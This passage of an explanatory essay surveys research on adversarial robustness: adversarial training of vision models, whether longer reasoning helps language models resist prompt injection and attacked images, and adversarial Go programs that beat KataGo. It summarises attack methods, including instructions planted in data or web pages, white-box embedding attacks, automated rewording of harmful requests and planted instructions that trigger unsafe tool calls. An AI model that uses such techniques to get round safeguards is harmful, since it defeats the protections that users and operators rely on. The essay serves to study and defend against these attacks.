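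The same researchers trained their own version, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start. It got 74.8% right on normal photographs and 60.0% under attack. ΔCLIP was also a larger network with more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. An earlier method, TeCoA, comes closer because it took a fully trained OpenAI CLIP encoder and trained it further on attacked ImageNet pictures. The resulting model got 42.5% right under attack. The extra training hardly affected its accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs but reduced it from 68.9% to 39.6% on ObjectNet, another collection of photographs.

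These results help locate the weakness. ΔCLIP's adversarial training changed only the image encoder and left the text encoder frozen, so its resistance must come from the image encoder. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training later, while teaching a language model to answer questions about images. The resulting model stopped working altogether with an ordinary CLIP encoder but became more robust with ΔCLIP. In the terms used for the Müller-Lyer lines, adversarial training partly repairs the faulty stage, which here is the image encoder. These results don't show whether a language model can instead reason its way past an attacked image.

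### Scaling up adversarial training

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from adversarial training with more data and larger or better networks. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table uses RobustBench's figures for every year except 2025.

| Year | Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
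|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Adversarial, with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Adversarial, with a larger network and extra data | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Adversarial, with 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Adversarial, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Adversarial, with a vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

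The 2025 result comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another with attention, as a language model does with words. The smaller transformer in the paper reached 71.3% accuracy under attack. A larger one reached 72.2%, and the smaller one reached 72.5% when trained for three times as long. With five times as much training, the larger model reached 75.0%.

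All these figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack might fool the network more often. For example, a method called MeanSparse scored 75.3% on the standard test, and Bunzel ranks it first based on that score. A stronger attack later reduced the score to 73.1%.

The largest gain in robustness on ImageNet came from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its system, AdvXL, reached 71.0% accuracy under attack at 4/255, up from 59.6% for the best earlier model, and 83.9% on normal images. It had a billion parameters and was trained on about a billion captioned images. To reduce computation, the researchers trained mostly on small images with weak attacks, then finished with full-sized images and stronger attacks. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model.

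AdvXL's smaller experiments varied model size and data separately, using a somewhat weaker attack than the headline test:

- With the standard ImageNet data, accuracy under attack rose from 52.5% for the smallest model to 54.7% for the middle one, but only to 54.9% for the largest.
- Giving the middle model more varied pictures, without showing it more pictures in total, raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%.
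- Training it for longer on the more varied pictures raised its accuracy to 58.3%.
- The largest model reached 68.2% when it also had the billion-image collection and much longer training.

A larger network alone therefore helped little without enough data. AdvXL also did well against kinds of perturbation that it hadn't trained on. In two tests that limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each value, its accuracy was 70.4% and 46.7%, each about 13 points higher than earlier models achieved. This is better evidence of a general repair than resistance to the trained attack alone, but the repair is far from complete, since AdvXL still misclassified more than half the images in the second test.

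### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of between 6 million and 316 million parameters on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* is constant. The fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

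Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose better combinations of model size and data. One of the resulting networks, with 79 million parameters, beat the previous leader, which had 267 million, using the same amount of training computation. But they estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their own best model. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their data and applies to one family of networks and one way of training them. Wu and colleagues have since done better with a different architecture, and Bartoldson and colleagues also think that better methods are needed.

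To find out why the ceiling was below 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which attacks had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. The people were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would also have been right on every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, almost exactly where the formula levels off.

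The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their labels claimed. An attack could, for example, turn a picture of a horse into a picture of something else. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without these images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.5%.

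This is a good reason to doubt that 100% is a sensible target on this benchmark, but the close match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. The human figure depends on three people who worked on the project and on a generous assumption about the other 7,371 images. It also doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack, because the attacks were optimised to fool the network, and nobody can calculate a gradient through a person's visual system to design the worst possible image for them.

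### Do robust networks see what people see?

A network could become more robust by learning to use the same features as people, or by becoming less sensitive to small changes while still categorizing images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested these possibilities with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

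People mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Each network predicted people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time, about chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network.

That result is weaker evidence against the networks than it sounds. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so whichever label a person chose, one network matched it and the other didn't. The scores therefore had to average about 50% no matter how well the networks recognized images. The experiment could show only whether one network was much closer to people than the others, and none was.

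In a fairer test by Reznik and colleagues, 17 other robust networks classified the same pictures. The networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement among people. The researchers had selected these pictures to confuse robust networks, so the gap may well be smaller on everyday photographs. But it suggests that adversarial training leaves differences from human vision that tests with small perturbations don't detect.

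Some of what fools networks also affects people. In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone reported that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an adversarial image. But people can guess the label without seeing the labeled object in the image. A person may notice that some meaningless stripes look more like a school bus than a guitar without thinking that they show a bus.

Other experiments suggest that adversarial images can also mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several, including one by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues in 2023. Another 2023 study, by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, found that small perturbations could make people misclassify ImageNet photographs, and that perturbations from an attack on a robust network did this more easily. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks rely more on features that people use, so an attacker has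 to change those features to succeed.

Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that images made to fool ordinary networks could also fool people, but only when people had limited time to classify them. With more time, people may reconsider a first impression or take in more of the picture. An ordinary image classifier can do neither, because it processes the same pixels once before answering.

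## Can longer reasoning correct a corrupted input?

Unlike an image classifier, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it has a chance to reconsider its first interpretation of the input. If that were enough to defeat attacks, developers could let the model reason for longer instead of having to predict what the attacks would look like.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied how much reasoning they asked the models to do and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not adversarially train the models for these tasks, and in the text experiments they used no special defensive prompts.

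### More reasoning against planted text

In the main task, the model had to solve a maths problem, such as multiplying two numbers. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any text between two tags, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

One attack filled the space inside the tags with worked examples that gave the wrong answer. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one case, the model had to multiply 66 by 53 after reading 22 examples that ended in 42. In its reasoning, the model considered following the pattern, noted that the examples were inside the tags, and worked out the correct answer, 3,498.

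A little reasoning could make an attack more likely to succeed. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that a model with very little reasoning couldn't work out what the attacker wanted, so it couldn't comply.

Longer reasoning also helped when the attacker planted instructions in a web page the model was reading, with attack success falling to zero in most settings. It even helped against a white-box attack, in which the attacker used gradients to choose vectors and inserted them directly into the model in place of words. These vectors can be unlike those of any real word. The attack nearly always worked with enough unrestricted vectors, but for a given attack strength, more reasoning lowered its success in almost every task.

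The exceptions were mostly tasks with ambiguous rules. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but not if the rule doesn't settle the case. In one test, an automated attacker rewrote harmful requests until the model gave useful information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts however much the model reasoned. Often it removed any sign of bad intent, and Zaremba and colleagues point out that answering the new request may not have broken the model's rules.

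Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed.

Findings about average reasoning length may also not hold in individual cases. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Another possibility is that the most confusing attacks caused both the long reasoning and the wrong answer.

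Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely. It must be able to separate its input into parts, such as data and instructions. There must be a rule about what to do, and the model must know the rule and be able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last condition. In the maths task, the tags marked the untrusted text and the real problem stood outside them, undamaged, so the model had everything it needed to answer correctly. These experiments therefore don't show that reasoning can recover information that an attack has corrupted.

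### When attackers can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the text experiments on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, cutting it off at a limit or adding "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. They put an unrelated instruction in a block of data in the prompt and told the model not to follow it. When the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, which matches what OpenAI found.

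These results are based only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the attacker's content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, and by this measure longer reasoning was less safe. As R1-Qwen-14B reasoned for longer, the share of cases with none of this content in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If every token has at least a probability *p* of containing something the attacker wants, then the probability that it appears somewhere in *L* tokens is at least

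1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants a secret password can get it from either the reasoning or the answer. But prompt injection usually aims to change what the model finally says or does, so Wu and colleagues are less concerned about exposed reasoning there. A model that starts to follow a planted instruction and then corrects itself has defended itself successfully.

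This changes if the model can act while it is reasoning. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call outside software partway through their reasoning, and planted instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reason resisted in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. This evidence is preliminary because the calls were simulated and the models had no built-in ability to make them. Still, a correction may come too late if the model has already acted, for example by sending an email.

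### The same defence on altered images

For images, Zaremba and colleagues used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues had altered in 2023, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Dong's team optimised the changes to fool several models they had access to, hoping the images would also fool Google's Bard chatbot. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded on 22% of Bard's image descriptions.

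OpenAI tested a version of o1 that can take images. The attack success rate, here the share of pictures the model mislabelled, fell from 46% with little reasoning to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. More reasoning also made the model better at labelling the original photographs, so part of this small improvement may not have come from resisting the attack. The images were not designed to fool o1, and an attack aimed at o1 would probably have succeeded more often.

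*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why reasoning helped so much less with images. It proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. For example, a model can follow a rule to disregard small disturbances in a picture only if it can still follow instructions while processing the attacked picture. It may not be able to if the picture is unlike anything it trained on. The hypothesis predicts that models that already resist attacks gain most from reasoning.

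To test this, McDonald and colleagues used three versions of LLaVA-1.5. The ordinary version had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA had a short course of it for its image encoder, and Delta2-LLaVA had the most, for both its image encoder and its language model. They also tested two much larger models without adversarial training. Each model labelled the Attack-Bard photographs both immediately and after writing a description of up to 500 tokens. Each cell of the table gives the result without reasoning, then with it. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the accuracy lost to the attack.

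| Model | Original images | Attacked images | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 0.0 → −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 36.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 44.0 → 49.5 |

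(The two large models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so their scores aren't directly comparable.)

On attacked images, only FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA improved significantly by McDonald and colleagues' strict standard, a *p*-value below 0.01. But the *p*-values for ordinary LLaVA's and Qwen's gains were 0.042 and 0.013, which would both pass the more common 0.05 threshold, so the results don't show that reasoning did nothing for them. The gains are also hard to tell apart with only 200 images. Delta2-LLaVA gained 4.5 points more than ordinary LLaVA, but the *p*-values imply a standard error of about 5 points for that difference.

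The last column is more informative because the loss should shrink if reasoning corrects the effects of an attack. It didn't shrink noticeably for any model, and it grew for the three undefended models because reasoning helped more with the original photographs than with the attacked ones. Delta2-LLaVA lost nothing to the attack even without reasoning, so its 11-point gain on attacked images is about the same benefit it got on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training had already defeated this attack, and reasoning helped with the normal difficulty of telling kinds of birds apart.

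Comparing LLaVA with FARE-LLaVA also helps locate the fault, because the two models differ only in their image encoder. Changing the encoder raised accuracy on attacked images from 38% to 56% without any reasoning. That gain was almost three times as large as the gain from reasoning with the old encoder.

LLaVA had written only a paragraph of description and had no special training in reasoning, so McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, which was trained to reason, and made it reason for up to thousands of tokens per image. The extra reasoning gave significant gains only after they had trained the encoder on attacked images. For a photograph of a weevil, the reasoning from the model with this encoder mentioned the beetle's distinctive snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning contained four mentions of a snout and a statement that there wasn't one, and its answer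 was wrong.

The InternVL results don't fit the rich-get-richer pattern perfectly, though. With almost no reasoning, some of the hardened encoders resisted the attack best, but their models gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the benefit that reasoning could have added.

In another experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to label the attacked pictures using only a description from one of the LLaVA models. Ordinary LLaVA described a water bird called an American coot as "a colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Across all the pictures, more reasoning didn't help Claude when the descriptions came from ordinary LLaVA. When Delta2-LLaVA described the coot as a black bird, possibly a duck, Claude chose the wrong bird after a little reasoning but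 correctly chose the coot after a lot. The experiment exaggerates the problem, since a short description contains less information than an encoder's output, but it illustrates how even a strong reasoner can fail to correct a bad description.

### When the attacker has the weights

The Attack-Bard pictures are fixed, so they don't show what happens when an attacker responds to the defence. McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the three LLaVA models. The attacker changed a photograph step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a football. The prompt instructed the model to rely on a sentence in the prompt if the picture conflicted with it, then stated up to five times that the ball was round.

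The measure was the average number of steps the attacker needed across 12 picture-question combinations. A dash means the attack had not succeeded after 100 steps.

| Model | Budget | Truth not stated | Stated once | Stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 16/255 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
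| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, repeating the truth made the attack on Delta2-LLaVA take about 2.5 times as many steps, but barely delayed the attack on ordinary LLaVA. FARE-LLaVA seemed to benefit more at the smaller budget, where the pictures were closer to those it was trained on, although its averages are imprecise. RICH predicts this pattern.

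However, McDonald and colleagues used an unusual definition of inference-time compute. They gave the models a longer prompt that contained the answer, rather than having them reason for longer. When they added random tokens instead, the benefit was smaller and less consistent, so the content of the prompt mattered.

It is also debatable whether the successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA produced errors. To make the model answer "cube", the attacker had to make the ball look like a box, and a person might have given the same answer. Ordinary LLaVA, by contrast, said "cube" when the ball still looked round and the prompt said it was round.

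An earlier study seems to contradict the claim that undefended models gain little from reasoning. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack on ordinary models that answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. On one set of questions, the attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 0.7% when it answered immediately but only to 36.2% when it reasoned first.

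However, the earlier attack targeted only the final answer, and reasoning put a long stretch of text between the picture and that answer. Wang and colleagues then designed a picture that also made the model skip its reasoning, even though it had been prompted to reason. Accuracy fell to 12.0%. On a second set of questions, accuracy fell from 57.0% under the simpler attack to 22.4% under the new one. Most of the apparent protection came from using an attack that was poorly suited to a model that reasons.

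The reasoning usually didn't correct the mistake. When the simpler attack succeeded, the written reasoning changed in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, even though the attack didn't target the reasoning. In one case, a model given an image of a panda with black patches around its eyes described a monkey in sunglasses and based its reasoning on that description.

### Tests on newer models

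McDonald and colleagues tested mostly small models, and say that larger ones still need testing. The best test since then is *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used a black-box attack on commercial models. The researchers altered 100 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to make the models describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. Another model judged whether the attacks succeeded.

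The attack fooled GPT-5 100% of the time at its low reasoning setting, 96% at medium and 99% at high. An older version of the attack succeeded 98%, 96% and 93% of the time at the same settings, a decline that might reflect a slight benefit from reasoning or chance. OpenAI's o3 was fooled 98% of the time. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned strange marks in the picture, but the answer still described what the attacker wanted.

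Vulnerability varied among newer models. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only 60% on GPT-6 Astra. Using two additional open models in the attack raised the GPT-6 Astra rate to 73%. With a quarter of the budget, no tested attack succeeded more than 20% of the time on any GPT-6 model. The cause of the improvement over GPT-5 is unknown, because the tests didn't vary how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned, and its vision system and training may also differ from GPT-5's.

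Training a model to reason doesn't seem to help much with ordinary damage to images either. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compared reasoning models with their base models on eight benchmarks with corrupted images. The reasoning models often scored differently from their base models on clean images, but both kept about the same share of their accuracy when the images were corrupted.

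Results from robots are harder to interpret. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compared three models that control a simulated robot arm. One didn't reason, one wrote a plan in words, and one refined its internal vectors in a loop without writing anything. The table shows how often each completed its tasks.

| Model | Random noise in the image | White-box attack at 8/255 |
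|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| Written reasoning | 92.7% | 49.8% |
| Internal loop | 14.8% | 0.0% |

The model with written reasoning did much better than the others under the white-box attack, but the models differ in more than their reasoning. Turning the written reasoning off made no detectable difference under random noise, and Trinh and colleagues don't report the same comparison under attack. A simpler white-box attack reversed the order: the model without reasoning succeeded 83.5% of the time, and the one that wrote a plan succeeded 55.8% of the time.

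The model with the internal loop failed every task under the white-box attack, whether it ran the loop 4, 8 or 12 times. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise concludes that compressing reasoning into a few internal vectors doesn't automatically keep the benefits of writing it out, because written reasoning gives a model more chances to reconsider a misleading first signal.

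The newer evidence on text is more favourable but mixed. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most held to their answers significantly better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

Some of Anthropic's own prompt injection tests compare the same model with and without extended thinking. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of one of the company's reports, covers models operating a computer. Single attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 12.0% of the time with extended thinking and 14.4% without it. For Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.43% with it and 0.39% without it. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser, with safeguards on, succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking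 and never without it. Thinking made little difference in these tests, and not always in the same direction. These results don't contradict the o1 results, since the tests compare only two settings and the success rates were often already close to zero. But they give little reason to expect that more thinking will reliably remove the remaining vulnerability.

### Closed to correction, or just unfamiliar?

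McDonald and colleagues attribute the failure on images to unfamiliar input, which is compatible with encapsulation. The encoder may give the wrong output because it has never seen anything like the attacked picture, and reasoning may fail to correct that output because the encoder takes no input from the reasoning. The encoder would then be closed to reasoning while it processes a picture, though training on attacked pictures can still repair it.

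Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference between text and images very well. The vectors that Zaremba and colleagues inserted into o1 were also unlike anything in normal text, yet longer reasoning usually helped. An important difference is that the model could still read the undamaged maths problem, whereas it has no undamaged copy of an attacked photograph. This suggests that reasoning helps when the model has another source for the right answer, much as a ruler helps someone compare the Müller-Lyer lines.

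The football experiment is a problem for this explanation. Ordinary LLaVA had another source, a sentence in the prompt describing the ball as round, but it still answered "cube", possibly because the attacker had optimised the picture against the whole model. The altered picture might have acted more like a command than an illusion, making the language model produce a particular word whatever it had read about the ball. LLaVA might also have failed to use the sentence because it is a much weaker reasoner than o1.

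An attack on the encoder alone would avoid some of this confusion. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes one that works against several models, even though the attacker doesn't use the language model to alter the picture. This is good evidence that corrupting the encoder's output is enough to cause the failure, but it doesn't establish that the output has lost the correct answer. The language model might be failing to use correct information from the encoder, as with the column of dots that Qwen misjudged.

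The readout test suggested for the Müller-Lyer lines would also help here, by checking whether a powerful classifier could identify the true category of an attacked picture from the encoder's output. If it could not, longer reasoning probably could not recover the category either. If it could, better training of the language model might help without any change to the encoder. The same pictures could then be given to a model with and without a truthful caption, and with different amounts of time to reason. If the caption helped but longer reasoning without it did not, that would be much stronger evidence of an encapsulated stage than the accuracy figures alone.

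## Can a superhuman system keep a weakness that amateurs can exploit?

Tests on vision-language models often leave it unclear how well the model reasons and whether its encoder's output still contains the right answer. The board game Go makes both easier to study. A program's results show how strong it is, and researchers can see its evaluation of any position and set exactly how much it looks ahead. The best programs also play far better than any person, so a general lack of skill can't explain their mistakes.

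Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills them all captures the group. Much of the skill is in judging which groups will survive.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, introduced KataGo, which became the strongest publicly available Go program. It joins a neural network to a search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives each possible next move a probability. The search then explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and the network evaluates each new position. Each of these steps is called a visit. In the standard version of this search, the program follows the move with the highest value of

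*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and *P* is the probability the network gave the move. *n* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore begins with the moves the network gave high probabilities and tries others as *N* grows.

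Search is the closest thing KataGo has to reasoning. Like a language model's written reasoning, it uses extra computation, doesn't change the weights, and can change the initial answer. It also makes KataGo much stronger. The version that researchers first attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

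Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second Go program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learnt only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. It started by playing at random against early, weak versions of KataGo, and the researchers moved it to stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win.

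The first adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but even an improved version won only 8% when KataGo used a small amount of search (16 visits per move).

Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a rule about passing and trained another adversary. It found a different weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the rule:

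| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Search clearly helped KataGo, but the difference between the last two rates may be chance, since each is based on only 50 games.

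Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary is still a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. It beats KataGo only by steering it into one kind of mistake.

### Rings of stones

The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones link up into a ring. The adversary then encircles the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The team's Go expert thought that someone with only a few months of play might find the moves that save the ring.

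David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. It could learn to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from each stone to the next. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly right. He estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so training had done little to push the network towards a better method.

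Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring is responsible by changing a single stone, which broke the ring without changing who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the boards with and without the ring very differently. The network's internal activity was similar for both boards in the earlier layers but diverged sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same parts, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake, though the mistake may begin earlier in the network.

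KataGo shares the weakness with at least two other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a beginner would normally never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learnt the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a public server, then won again after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine is a strong amateur, about as good at Go as an international master is at chess, so these results don't show that any amateur could win this way. But *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, mentions a much weaker player who also reported success.

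### What search inherits from the network

The search relies on the network's evaluations, so a line of play that loses the ring looks safe unless the search follows it almost to the capture. It also uses the network's move probabilities to choose which moves to try. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that an untried move starts with a *Q* 0.1 below the favourite's. If the network gives the move a probability of 0.001, the search first tries it after about 12,000 visits, and at 0.0001 it takes about a million. Gwern, a commenter on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, suggested that such low probabilities may keep the search from finding the capture.

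When the search finds that a ring will die, it changes *Q* for the moves leading to it but doesn't change the network, so the network can make the same mistake about a similar ring in another line of play. During a game, then, the network is an encapsulated stage, and the search can only compensate for its errors. Between games, training can change the network by teaching it to imitate the results of KataGo's searches. After KataGo started training on ring positions, Wu wrote in the forum thread that most of the improvement was in positions close to the capture, and that the learning would need more rounds to "propagate backward" to earlier positions.

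Wang and colleagues measured how much search it took to correct the mistake. Pelrine picked the last winnable position from each of ten games that KataGo had lost. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

These games came from an early version of the adversary. A later version, trained against deeper search, learnt to set its traps further ahead. In the games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo made the decisive mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. A search that considers ten moves at every turn has to examine 100 times as many positions to look two moves further. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move every time.

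Unlimited search would solve the problem, because it could follow every line to the end of the game without relying on the network's evaluation. No computer can do this for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Limited search works as a defence when the network's mistake becomes clear within a few moves, as it did with the passing trick. An attacker who can delay the point where the mistake becomes clear can make the necessary search require more computation than is practical.

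### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness from the network itself.

Wu had started the first, a form of adversarial training, in December 2022 by beginning about 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. This soon stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. By the end of 2023, Tseng and colleagues had two new attackers. One used rings and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other tricked KataGo into giving away two stones and won 91% at 512 visits. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training, which cut these rates to 3% and 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won most of its games against the improved KataGo.

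For the second defence, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo learnt to beat each attacker over 95% of the time with 256 visits per move. But a final attacker defeated it with a ring that had a different shape inside.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. With enough search, the program played at about the level of the best humans, but it still evaluated rings incorrectly. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 search visits. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the original position correctly.

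| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer result is strong evidence that convolution isn't the only cause of the weakness. The rarity of rings in practice games could still be a cause. The result is weaker evidence of how hard a transformer is to attack, because this one had little training and its attacker had more than four times as much. Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger KataGo networks that appeared from May 2024. They report that a separate team's hybrid of the two architectures was stronger and more robust than a similar convolutional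 network, but still vulnerable.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think training against enough different attacks might eventually work. So far, though, KataGo has had to learn each variant separately, while a person would recognise them all as the same trick.

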